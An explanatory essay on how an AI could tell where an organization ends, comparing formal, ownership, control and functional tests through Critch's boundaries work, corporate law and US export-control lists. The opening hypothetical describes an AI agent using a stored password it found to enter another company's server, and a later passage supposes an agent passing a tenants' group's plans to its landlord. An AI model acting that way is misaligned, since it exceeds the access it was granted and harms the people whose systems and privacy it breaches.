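# Where an organization ends: formal, control and functional tests for constraints on AI

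## Why an AI would need to know where an organization ends

An organization is a group of people who act together under one name, such as a company, a ministry, a hospital or a charity. Courts, tax offices and banks have long had to decide where one organization stops and the next begins, because debts and permissions depend on the answer. The question is hardest in business, where a large firm is usually a corporate group, made up of a parent company and the subsidiaries it holds shares in, which may hold shares in other companies. AI systems now face the same question because developers and customers give them instructions that mention organizations, such as to stay out of other companies' systems or to refuse to serve a particular company. An AI cannot follow such an instruction without some view of which people, companies and machines the name covers.

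Suppose a company called Alder owns 60% of Birch and all of Elm, which makes Birch and Elm sister companies. Birch tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, to delete duplicate customer records from "our systems". The agent finds a stored password, tries it, and gains access to a server that belongs to Elm, where nobody knows about the job. If "our" means the company that gave the order, the agent should leave the server at once. If it means everything under Alder's ownership, Elm's duplicates are part of the job. If it means the people and machines that run as one business, the answer depends on how Birch and Elm work together day to day, which the agent can hardly learn from a login screen.

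### Boundaries as an idea in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that an AI could be safe in large part by respecting boundaries, without first learning everything that people value. Andrew Critch came to this idea through bargaining theory, the mathematics of how parties divide the gains from a deal. Its standard solutions depend on a disagreement point, the outcome that each side falls back on if talks fail. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) points out that this fallback stays fixed only if something protects it. Going home and getting on with life is not a real alternative to a bad deal if the other side can enter your home. The same reasoning applies to firms. A supplier negotiating with Alder can walk away only if Alder's agents cannot get into its accounts in the meantime.

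Critch's examples of boundaries include the cell membrane, the skin, a fence around a yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border. He also describes a workplace as a sort of living system, with its own protection against unwanted information. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a layer between an inside and an outside. If you know the present state of the inside and the layer, also knowing the state of the outside doesn't help you predict what the inside will do next. Critch divides the world into an environment, an interior (which he calls the viscera), a passive boundary through which the system perceives, and an active boundary through which it acts.

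```
environment  →  passive boundary (perceptions)  →  interior
environment  ←  active boundary (actions)       ←  interior

no direct arrow between environment and interior
```

The blanket is "directed" because influence flows inward and outward through different channels, and "approximate" because real boundaries leak. Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, written I(X ; Y | Z), which is the amount that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Let E, P, A and V stand for the present states of the environment, the passive boundary, the active boundary and the interior, and let a prime mark the next moment:

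- infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
- exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Critch combines each quantity over time, for instance by averaging, and both are zero for a perfect boundary. The definition also requires that the interior and the boundary together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going.

On this view, Elm's passive boundary might include its customer inbox and order desk, and its active boundary the contracts it signs and the goods it ships. An agent that edits Elm's records with a stray password bypasses both. Critch allows for harmless crossings, such as when two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, each acting on its own decision rule. By analogy, Elm could invite the agent in. But consent must come from somebody with the standing to give it. Birch's manager can let the agent into Elm's server only if Birch and Elm are one organization, or if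 Alder may decide for both, so judging whether the consent is valid again requires knowing where the organization ends.

The mathematics does not settle that question by itself. Infiltration measures how well a proposed division of the world holds up, and somebody (or some search procedure) has to propose the division. One division may hold up tolerably for Elm, another for Elm's accounts department and a third for Alder's whole group, much as a cell and the body around it can both have boundaries. If Birch and Elm happen to sit behind one firewall, Critch's own example would enclose the pair of them. (Researchers have also disputed whether a Markov blanket suits a thing whose parts change, which matters for the functional test.)

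The most ambitious use of the idea comes from David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and went on to direct the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposed the "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It holds that there is a set of features of possible futures that humans can understand, that keeping every feature near zero makes existential safety highly probable, and that doing so is feasible. davidad was optimistic largely because of work by Critch and Scott Garrabrant toward formalizing boundaries. If the hypothesis holds, a designer could write a fairly short list of violations and check an AI's plans against it without a complete theory of the good.

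In January 2024, davidad answered test cases under the post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. In his account, an action pierces a boundary if it makes a simple model of the protected being, in which the being senses, decides and acts, predict worse than a rival model that has the same parts but lets influence cross the boundary freely. He judged that ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, that enclosing someone's house in concrete with the person inside probably does, and that destroying all of a person's food sources almost surely does not. Because of the food case, he would add a few positive goals, such as clean water and sustenance. He was unsure about manipulative advertising and called it a weak point of the concept.

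The list would fit companies even less well. An AI that bought up every part Elm needs would ruin Elm without piercing any boundary. Theft of information also fits poorly. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language reworking of Critch's definition, equates a violation with infiltration across a human's blanket and sets aside exfiltration, the loss of privacy. That may be a fair priority for human bodies, but a company may have more to fear from someone who copies its customer list without changing anything.

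Critch extends the idea further beyond human beings than davidad does. In a plan for an AI company, reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch holds that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to be "transferable across species and scales of organization". In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), davidad asks for plans that do not violate "the natural boundaries of humans", and the list has no entry for institutions. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the interviewer suggested that the idea covers humans first, to some degree plants and animals, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". davidad replied "yes, to first order", but he was agreeing to a tentative suggestion and gave no method for finding the edge of an institution.

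One commenter on the dialogue noted that boundaries such as property rights or a town's sovereignty depend on culture, law and custom and vary wildly, and suggested building AI systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. A commenter on Critch's first post wanted evidence that the theory could also be used to identify spurious boundaries that should be disregarded. Both are right about companies, but their demands conflict. A shell company (a registered company with no significant business of its own) is one of the clearest examples of a spurious boundary, yet the law protects its separateness just as it protects that of a factory with a thousand workers.

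Later work at ARIA has not removed the difficulty. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how the programme turned toward general tools for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as proofs grow in scale, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A verified firewall, davidad's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025, is an example. A proof can show that the firewall passes only the traffic its specification allows, but whoever writes the specification must first decide whether Elm's server belongs on the same side as Birch's.

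### Protective and restrictive constraints

Protective constraints, the kind discussed so far, forbid an AI to intrude on or harm an organization, so a company benefits from being covered. Many other constraints are restrictive. They require an AI or its developer to deny something to an organization, as when a government forbids sales to a listed company, so being covered is a burden. Critch's blankets offer little help with restrictive constraints, because the quality of a company's boundary doesn't indicate whether anyone should refuse to serve it.

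The difference matters because companies will argue for whichever answer suits them. Suppose Alder owns 30% of Dogwood's shares and picks its chief executive, and the two companies share computer systems. If an AI has orders to keep out of Alder's systems, Dogwood will want to count as part of Alder and will correctly point out that they share systems. If the AI instead has orders not to serve Alder, Dogwood will want to count as separate, and its lawyers will correctly point out that others own 70% of its shares.

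Elm benefits from counting as part of Alder when the AI seeking access works for an outsider. But when the AI works for Birch, Elm's sister company, the same membership could hurt Elm, because the intrusion would count as an internal matter. So a protective constraint can raise two questions: whether it covers Elm, and whose permission the AI needs to enter.

### The tests and the Alder group

There are three ways to decide where an organization ends. The formal test uses recorded legal facts, and its simplest version treats each registered entity (a company or other body that exists in law because it appears in an official register) as a separate organization. The second approach uses ownership or control. An ownership test groups companies when one holds at least a stated share of another, directly or through a chain, while a control test groups them when one can direct the other's important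 decisions, whatever share it holds. The functional test identifies an organization by how its parts work and decide together, regardless of their legal status.

These tests can be written as rules or standards. A rule is a legal norm whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as "50 percent or more", while a standard, such as "effective control", gets its content when someone applies it. Formal and ownership tests suit rules, and control and functional tests more often suit standards, though a drafter can make a standard more like a rule by listing the facts that count.

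The full Alder group has five companies:

- Alder, the parent.
- Birch, in which Alder owns 60%.
- Cedar, in which Birch owns 50%.
- Dogwood, in which Alder owns 30%. Many small investors hold the rest, Alder picks the chief executive, and the two companies share computer systems.
- Elm, which Alder owns entirely and which runs itself.

The table lists the companies that each test groups with Alder. It assumes that every share carries one vote, that the ownership test's threshold is about half, and that the control test depends on who *can* direct a company, whether or not they do.

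| Company | Formal test | Ownership test | Control test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on facts not given |
| Cedar | No | **Depends on wording** | **Depends on wording** | Depends on facts not given |
| Dogwood | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elm | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether Cedar is part of the organization depends on the wording of the test. Under "more than 50 percent", Cedar is outside because Birch owns exactly half of it. Under "50 percent or more", Cedar is inside if the test applies to each link in the chain separately, since Alder owns 60% of Birch and Birch owns 50% of Cedar. If the test instead multiplies the stakes, Alder owns 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of Cedar, and Cedar is outside. A control test must specify whether the power to block decisions counts as control. With half the votes, Birch can stop any decision that needs a majority, but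 it cannot force one through if the other half votes together against it.

Other cells would also change if a drafter chose different assumptions. A 25% threshold would add Dogwood to the ownership column, and a control test based on who actually gives the orders would exclude Elm. The functional column has gaps because shareholdings alone are not enough to tell whether Birch and Alder work as one business. Someone would have to examine how the two operate.

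A test is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. Suppose the purpose is to deny a service to every business that Alder actually steers. A majority-ownership rule is under-inclusive because it misses Dogwood, which Alder steers without owning a majority, and over-inclusive because it catches Elm, which Alder majority-owns but does not steer. If the purpose is instead to keep money from Alder's shareholders, the rule is right to catch Elm, because Elm's profits belong to Alder however independently its managers behave. The harm done by an error also depends on the constraint. A restrictive constraint that covers too much denies a service to an innocent company, which will probably complain, whereas a protective constraint that covers too little may let an agent go through a company's records before anyone there knows that a question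 arose.

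## The registered entity as the boundary

Under the formal test, each of the Alder group's five registered companies is a separate organization, so an order from one carries no authority in the systems of the other four. The case for this test rests on what a company register records and how little an AI has to decide to use it.

### What registration creates

To form a company, the founders send a registrar its proposed name, its office address, the names of its first directors and shareholders, and a constitution (the rules for running it). The registrar gives the company a number and issues a dated certificate. From that date the company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and it continues to exist when its founders sell their shares or die. A British company can change its name but keeps its number, so the number is the better identifier. Company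 numbers are unique only within one register, whereas the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code, works across countries.

Birch's agent, which has just found its way into an unfamiliar server, would run the check like this:

1. Take the name of the company that holds the server, say from the hosting contract: Elm.
2. Find Elm's entry in the official register and read off its number.
3. Compare that number with the number of the company that gave the order, Birch.
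4. If the numbers match, carry on. If they differ, leave, unless somebody with authority at Elm gives permission.

The register also helps with the last step because it lists Elm's directors, so an agent that needs valid consent knows whom to ask. But it doesn't show which company holds a given server. Someone has to connect the machine to a name first, and the other tests need that too.

### The case for the test

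Anyone can look up a company before dealing with it, so Elm does not have to explain its limits to every agent. An auditor, a judge and two agents from rival developers will also get the same answer if they compare the same two numbers on the same day. If an agent gets the answer wrong, the mistake is easy to prove.

The test also leaves the AI almost no discretion to abuse, because the AI only has to compare two numbers. An agent trying to finish Birch's job has a reason to conclude that Elm belongs to "our systems". A test based on how closely the two companies cooperate would give it arguments for that conclusion and leave much more room for persuasion, including by a user who insists that everyone in the group is really one company.

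Finally, the law treats the companies as separate. The classic authority is the House of Lords' *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (decided in November 1896 but usually cited as 1897, the year it was reported). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a new company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his wife and children held the other six. When the company failed and could not pay its creditors, the lower courts ordered Salomon to cover its debts. The House of Lords reversed them. Lord Macnaghten called the company "at law a different person altogether" from the people who had formed it, even if the same people ran the same business as before. CaseOn, a service that summarizes judgments, stresses that the reasoning was formal: Salomon had met the statute's requirements, including seven registered members, and his motives were irrelevant.

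The US Supreme Court applied the same principle to a corporate group in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. The Court held that owning and controlling a subsidiary does not by itself make the parent liable. The parent must pay if it abused the separation badly enough for a court to disregard it, known as piercing the corporate veil, or if it operated the plant itself. The Court also accepted that a director of both companies can act for one of them at a time. By the same logic, a manager with posts at both Alder and Elm could admit the agent to Elm's server, but only when acting for Elm.

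Both cases were about who pays, so applying them to what an AI should do takes a further step. That step seems fairly short for protective constraints. The server is Elm's property, Birch owns no part of Elm, and even Alder, which owns all of Elm, normally has to act through Elm's directors. The argument is much weaker for restrictive constraints. A government that forbids sales to Alder usually cares about where the goods end up, and the rule that Alder needn't pay Elm's debts has little bearing on that.

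### Named lists

A named list is the purest form of the formal test. The drafter writes out the organizations, and the checker only has to see whether a name is on the list. The list can include bodies that are not in any company register, such as a ministry.

The best-known example in the technology trade is the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has published since 1997. It names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals, and sending them specified American goods, software or technology requires a license. According to the Bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), a listing does not in itself extend to subsidiaries, parents, sister companies or other "legally distinct" affiliates. It does extend to branches and operating divisions, because they are legally part of the listed entity. If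 the list named Alder, a sales office that Alder ran abroad would be covered and Elm would not. Removal also takes effect at a definite point, because a company that asks to leave the list stays on it until a committee of officials has approved the request and the government has published a notice.

Even so, applying the list takes judgment. The Bureau tells exporters to treat "123 Queens Road East" and "123 Queens Street East" as the same address, and to assume a match if they cannot confidently rule one out. When a customer's name is close to a listed one, they should compare officers, business activities and contact details. They should also inquire further when a customer shares an address with a listed company. The Bureau also considers conduct when the name check finds no match. An unlisted company that acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed one, to obtain items the listed company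 could not otherwise buy, is probably breaking the law whether or not the two are affiliated.

### The Mythos 5 list

In June 2026 the US government used a named list to decide who could use an AI model. Claude Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or a related model, Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The criterion was precise, but Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

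Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to what he called "certain trusted partners". Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that these were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter granted the exemption to named entities. As quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it lifted the license requirement for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". Anthropic therefore no longer had to sort the staff of the listed organizations by nationality.

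The sentence covers a listed entity's employees and does not mention its affiliates. If Annex A had named Alder, a foreign engineer on Alder's payroll could have used the model. On a literal reading, a foreign engineer doing the same work on Elm's payroll could not, unless the annex also named Elm or added words such as "and its subsidiaries" after Alder's name. No such wording appears in press accounts of the letter, and Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, wrote that it was unclear which companies would be selected. Affiliates therefore probably had to be named to be covered.

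Writing such a list takes care even when everyone knows the organizations. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June, among them "Alphabet Inc.'s Google". Whoever writes a formal list has to be more precise than ordinary speech requires and specify whether it covers Google, its parent Alphabet, or both, and whether it covers Alphabet's other companies, such as the self-driving car firm Waymo. The question became less urgent when the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

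### New companies, large groups and groups with no registration

Forming a new company is cheap and quick. Companies House, the British company register, has charged £100 for an online incorporation since February 2026 and usually completes it within 24 hours. If a supplier refuses only the customers on a banned list, a new company can buy freely until somebody notices it. A list of approved customers prevents this, because a new company can't buy anything until somebody adds it. An AI that treats every unlisted company as acceptable therefore relies on whoever maintains the list to keep up with people who can form a new company in a day.

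Courts have faced the same problem. In the 1992 English case *Creasey v Breachwood Motors*, Creasey won a judgment against his former employer, but the company's assets had already gone to a second company with the same directors and shareholders. The judge let him pursue the second company instead. In 1998 the Court of Appeal said courts should no longer treat that decision as authoritative, which shows how reluctant English judges are to look beyond the registered entity even when the result seems unfair.

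A second weakness is that one business may consist of many entities. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, found in its *World Investment Report 2016* that the 100 largest multinationals averaged more than 500 affiliates each, in more than 50 countries. A ban that names only the parent of such a group leaves hundreds of companies free to buy. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) estimates that extending the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries would add tens of thousands of entities. Sayari sells ownership data and so benefits from a high estimate, but the order of magnitude is plausible given UNCTAD's figures.

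Virginia Tech's *NDAA Companies*, a purchasing list, names the units of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, almost country by country, including Malaysia, Pakistan, Poland, Singapore and Spain. It misspells two of them as "Hivision Romania" and "Hivision Russia", so a program that looked for exact matches would miss both. For another Hikvision company, Maxio Technology, the list adds "and its subsidiaries". This keeps the list shorter, but the reader now has to find out who owns what, which a named list was supposed to make unnecessary.

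For protective constraints, the most serious gap concerns groups that have never registered. In English law, a tenants' group with a mailing list, a shared folder and a plan to challenge its landlord is usually an unincorporated association, which has no legal personality apart from its members. An AI told to keep out of the systems of "other registered entities" could read the group's folder without breaking its instruction. The same is true of informal aid networks, many religious and indigenous communities, and most protest movements. Respecting the members' privacy as individuals protects each member's messages, but it protects the group's common plans less well, since no single member may own them. Registering isn't always a good answer either, because it generally means giving officers' names to the state, which a dissident network may have excellent reasons to avoid.

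### Closing gaps by amendment

A formalist can concede all of this and reply that drafters can close a known gap by amending the rule. Once they learn that Alder is buying through Elm, they can add Elm. If tenants' groups deserve protection, a new clause can protect them. The rule gets longer but stays precise, and nobody has to trust the AI's judgment in the meantime. Lutnick allowed for this in his letter by reserving the right to change the list of approved entities at any time.

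Recent additions to the Entity List offer some support for the reply. In November 2026 the Bureau added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes six of them as affiliates of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the full names. Three of the companies, MSFusion, Speedmatrix and Swiftdata, would not turn up in a search for "Megaspeed", so naming them closed a gap. Under the Bureau's general policy, the entry for Apex does not extend to its parent.

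But the amendment was slow. ChinaTechNews reports that the investigation began in 2024 and that investigators asked the chip maker Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list the next month, 17 months before the government acted. House Judiciary Democrats (2026), citing press reports, alleged that Lutnick had obstructed the listing. Whether or not that is true, a list of named entities changes only when someone with authority over it decides to change it. An AI developer could probably act as fast as Nvidia did if it learned of the problem.

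The government has also tried to close the gap for all subsidiaries at once. A rule of September 2025 extended the Entity List to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business lobby, objected that dropping the "legally distinct" standard would shift the burden of compliance onto companies and leave them virtually no room for error (NFTC, 2025). The council fairly describes what exporters would lose. Its objection also shows a limit to the formalist reply, because an amendment broad enough to catch unnamed subsidiaries replaces the formal test with an ownership test.

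Amending a constraint after it fails works worst when the constraint is meant to protect someone. A seller that discovers a front company can at least refuse the next order, but once an agent has read the tenants' plans and passed them to the landlord, a better rule will help only the next group.

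## Majority ownership as the boundary

If a supplier must refuse Alder, then under a majority-ownership test it must also refuse Birch and Elm, even though neither is on any list. The test would also cover a subsidiary that Alder forms tomorrow from its first day, because Alder would own its shares.

Sanctions and export officials rely on the majority-ownership test more than anyone, though Anthropic also applies a 50% threshold to its own customers. Those who use the test like it because shareholdings can be followed across national borders, where company registers stop. If Alder, Birch and Cedar are in three countries, one chain of shares still connects them. The test is also numerical, so two people with the same shareholder records and formula will get the same answer, and an AI agent can use a short program to do the calculation.

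Shareholdings are also better evidence than names. In November 2025 the US government removed a Chinese subsidiary of the American distributor Arrow Electronics from the Entity List. According to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), a company called Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), unconnected to the American firm, stayed on the list. Six aliases related to the American firm had been listed under the Hong Kong company's entry. Checking who owned each company would probably have distinguished the two.

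### The Treasury's 50 Percent Rule

The best-known ownership test is that of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office. OFAC lists "blocked persons", people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not deal. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014) extends the block to any entity in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, "individually or in the aggregate, directly or indirectly". Adding holdings together was new in 2014. If two blocked persons each own 25 percent of a company, the company is blocked, even if the two owners don't know each other.

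Adding together the stakes of different listed owners makes sense for a sanctions office, which wants to keep money from everyone on its list. It is an odd way to define an organization, since two strangers who each own a quarter of a company are not a single organization. An AI instructed to refuse Alder only has to count Alder's stake, but if its instructions name forty companies, someone has to decide whether to add their stakes together.

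OFAC's definition of "indirectly", reproduced in Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, covers shares that blocked persons hold through another entity of which they own at least half. In OFAC's first example, a blocked person owns 50% of Entity A, which owns 50% of Entity B, and B counts as blocked. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that if blocked persons own less than half of the intermediate entity, OFAC disregards that entity's stake and does not credit them with a proportion of it.

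### Two ways to follow a chain

OFAC's method is recursive, which means that each step builds on the result of the one before. X controls Y if X and the companies it already controls together hold at least the threshold in Y. ("Control" is only a label for the result of the count here, and X may never give Y an order.) For Alder, the procedure runs like this:

1. Start with a set that contains only Alder.
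2. For each company outside the set, add up the shares that members of the set hold in it directly.
3. Add every company whose total reaches the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds nothing.

With a threshold of "50 percent or more", the first pass adds Birch (60%) and Elm (100%). Dogwood stays out at 30%, and Cedar's total is zero because Alder holds no Cedar shares. On the second pass, Birch's shares count too, so Cedar's total rises to 50% and Cedar joins. The third pass adds nothing. With a threshold of "more than 50 percent", Cedar's 50% is not enough, so only Birch and Elm join.

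The wording also determines whether groups can overlap. Suppose a competitor owns the other half of Cedar. If the threshold is "50 percent or more", Cedar belongs to both groups, and if it is "more than 50 percent", Cedar belongs to neither. A ban on sales can still work when groups overlap, but an agent that needs to know who may let it into Cedar's systems would find two groups with that authority under the first wording and none under the second.

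The multiplicative method instead multiplies the stakes along each route from owner to company and adds up the routes. Let A be the matrix, or grid of numbers, in which row *i*, column *j* gives the share of company *j* that company *i* holds directly. Then A² gives the holdings that run through one intermediate company, A³ those that run through two, and so on. The total is called integrated ownership, and with I as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) it has a compact form:

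```
integrated ownership = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)^(-1) A

A                   Alder   Birch   Cedar
        Alder       0       0.60    0
        Birch       0       0       0.50
        Cedar       0       0       0

(I − A)^(-1) A      Alder   Birch   Cedar
        Alder       0       0.60    0.30
        Birch       0       0       0.50
        Cedar       0       0       0
```

The new entry is Alder's 30% share of Cedar. The results for the whole group are:

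| Company | Recursive, "50 percent or more" | Recursive, "more than 50 percent" | Alder's integrated ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | In | In | 60% |
| Cedar | In | Out | 30% |
| Dogwood | Out | Out | 30% |
| Elm | In | In | 100% |

Alder's integrated share is 30% in both Cedar and Dogwood, yet the recursive method can include Cedar and never includes Dogwood. The integrated share measures Alder's claim on profits. If Cedar pays $100 in dividends and Birch passes on everything it receives, $30 reaches Alder. Alder's voting power isn't diluted in the same way, because its majority in Birch lets it decide how Birch casts all of its votes at Cedar. The gap between profits and voting power widens as the chain gets longer. In a chain of four 51% stakes, the top company is entitled to about 7% of the bottom company's profits, though it can win the vote at every link. The recursive method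 therefore suits a constraint about whom Alder can control, while multiplying the stakes suits one about who profits.

Multiplication can also include a company that recursion leaves out. Suppose Alder buys 45% of a new company, Fir, and Dogwood buys 20%. Alder's integrated share is 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 51%. The recursive method counts only Alder's own 45%, because Dogwood is outside the set. An instruction that covers companies Alder "majority-owns, directly or indirectly" doesn't specify which method to use, so two careful programmers could give opposite answers about Fir.

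### Circular shareholdings

Companies sometimes hold shares in each other. Suppose Cedar buys 20% of Birch from Birch's small investors, which leaves those investors with 20%. The recursive method still works because it only ever adds companies to its set. Once Birch and Cedar are both in the set, going around the loop again adds nothing, and the procedure stops.

Under multiplication, each trip from Birch to Cedar and back multiplies a stake by 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. Alder's share of Birch is therefore 0.60 + 0.06 + 0.006 and so on, which adds up to 0.60 / (1 − 0.10) = 66.7%. Its share of Cedar is half of that, 33.3%. The matrix formula calculates this infinite sum in one step. Alder's share of Birch exceeds its direct 60% stake because all of Birch's profits must eventually reach owners outside the loop. Alder gets 66.7% of them, Birch's small investors 22.2% and Cedar's other owners 11.1%.

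The formula overstates the shares held by companies inside the loop. It gives Cedar 22.2% of Birch, although Cedar holds only 20%, because it also counts routes that pass back through Cedar. If two companies held 90% of each other, it would give each about 474% of the other. Dividing a company's integrated share in another company by one plus its integrated share in itself corrects this. Cedar's integrated share in itself is 11.1%, and 0.222 / 1.111 gives 20% again. If two companies owned each other completely, I − A would have no inverse and the formula would give no answer. That seems reasonable, since no outsider would own either company.

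The recursive method can also fail when ownership is circular. Suppose Dogwood owns 60% of Hazel, and Hazel owns 25% of Dogwood. Alder owns 30% of Dogwood, so Alder and Hazel together hold a majority. But the method can't count Hazel's shares until Hazel is in the set, and Hazel can enter only through Dogwood, so both are left out. That is often the right result, because Dogwood's managers decide how Hazel votes and might use those votes to keep Alder from gaining control. It is probably wrong in this group, because Alder picks Dogwood's chief executive, which the shareholdings don't show.

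### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the Treasury's ownership threshold for its Entity List. Until then, a listing did not cover companies that were "legally distinct" from the listed one. Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions automatically extend to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50 percent or more (Federal Register, 2025). The Bureau applied the same threshold to its list of military buyers and to some of the Treasury's blocked persons.

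In the Bureau's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C. C is covered, and the stricter of its two owners' license requirements applies. If C owns half of Company D, D is also covered, although multiplying the stakes would give the listed owners only 25% of it. The example plainly applies the ownership test recursively, but the law firm Davis Polk noted that the Bureau's published answers to exporters did not repeat the Treasury's guidance on indirect holdings, and the firm could say only that a similar analysis was likely.

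The rule runs down the ownership chain, not up. If the list named Birch, the rule would add Cedar but neither Alder nor Elm, though the Bureau advises caution with a listed company's parent. Other rules start from the ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes November 2026 controls on data centers that provide "significant" computing power from advanced AI chips to certain customers, including any whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center therefore has to trace a customer's ownership upward. Whoever tells an AI to refuse "Birch's organization" should likewise specify whether that includes the companies above Birch, below it or both.

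The Bureau said it made the change because listed companies could set up new foreign companies to obtain restricted goods, and officials spent much effort adding those companies one by one. It also said exporters had experience with the 50 percent count from Treasury sanctions. A letter from Senator Wyden's office (2025) later defended the rule as closing a "critical loophole".

The Bureau excluded the Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods officials could not confirm, from its ownership test because a failed check on one company is not necessarily evidence about its subsidiaries.

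### Objections and suspension

Exporters objected first to the rule's scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) counted more than 3,000 parties already on the Entity List. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, estimated that the rule covered more than 20,000 Chinese entities (USCBC (2025)). The Bureau expected only 245 more license applications a year, which the National Foreign Trade Council called "a substantial under-estimate" (NFTC). These groups speak for companies that lose sales, but 20,000 entities and 245 applications are hard to reconcile unless most of the added companies buy little from America or exporters stop selling to them rather than apply for licenses. Alper (2025), in *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports*, reported the National Foreign Trade Council's claim that the rule had caused an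 "immediate pause of billions in U.S. exports".

A more damaging objection is that the rule may not give everyone the same answer. The Bureau conceded that the government's public screening list would no longer name every company under Entity List restrictions. Exporters would have to identify the others themselves, and they are liable even for honest mistakes. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that commercial screening services reach different conclusions about the same company because they use different data. An answer can also become outdated when shares change hands. The trade council read the rule as requiring a new check before every shipment. USCBC added that the Treasury's model does not fully fit export controls, because the Treasury uses a single list and ownership intelligence that the government itself produces.

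Exporters all apply the same ownership calculation, but they don't all have the same information. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, the Bureau requires the exporter to determine the size of the stake, get a license or find an exception that applies. The trade council proposed that the government publish a watchlist of the affiliates it has identified. This would combine the tests sensibly, since officials would use ownership to compile the list and exporters would only have to look up names.

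On the day of the announcement, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025). The ministry later complained, in remarks translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, that the US rule extended the list to thousands of Chinese enterprises. But in October China adopted a 50% rule of its own, so it evidently objected more to being the target than to the method. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) explains that China's rule extended a presumption of denial to affiliates in which a listed company holds at least half the equity, and that it was the first of its kind in China's export controls.

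The American rule was in force for six weeks. The United States suspended it from November 10, 2025, after trade talks in Kuala Lumpur. Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025) presented the suspension as part of carrying out what the two sides had agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. Instead, in November 2026, the bureau extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China extended a pause on six of its own export-control notices to the same date, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026).

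The American government did not take the exporters' comments into account in either suspension notice, so the pause does not show whether it accepts their objections. The pause also creates a problem for anyone who borrows a legal test for an AI. The meaning of an instruction to refuse "everyone the Entity List covers" changed in September 2025, changed back in November, and may change again in January. An AI that learned the rule from documents written in October 2025 would refuse companies that the list no longer covers.

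### Elm, and owners who stop at 49.9%

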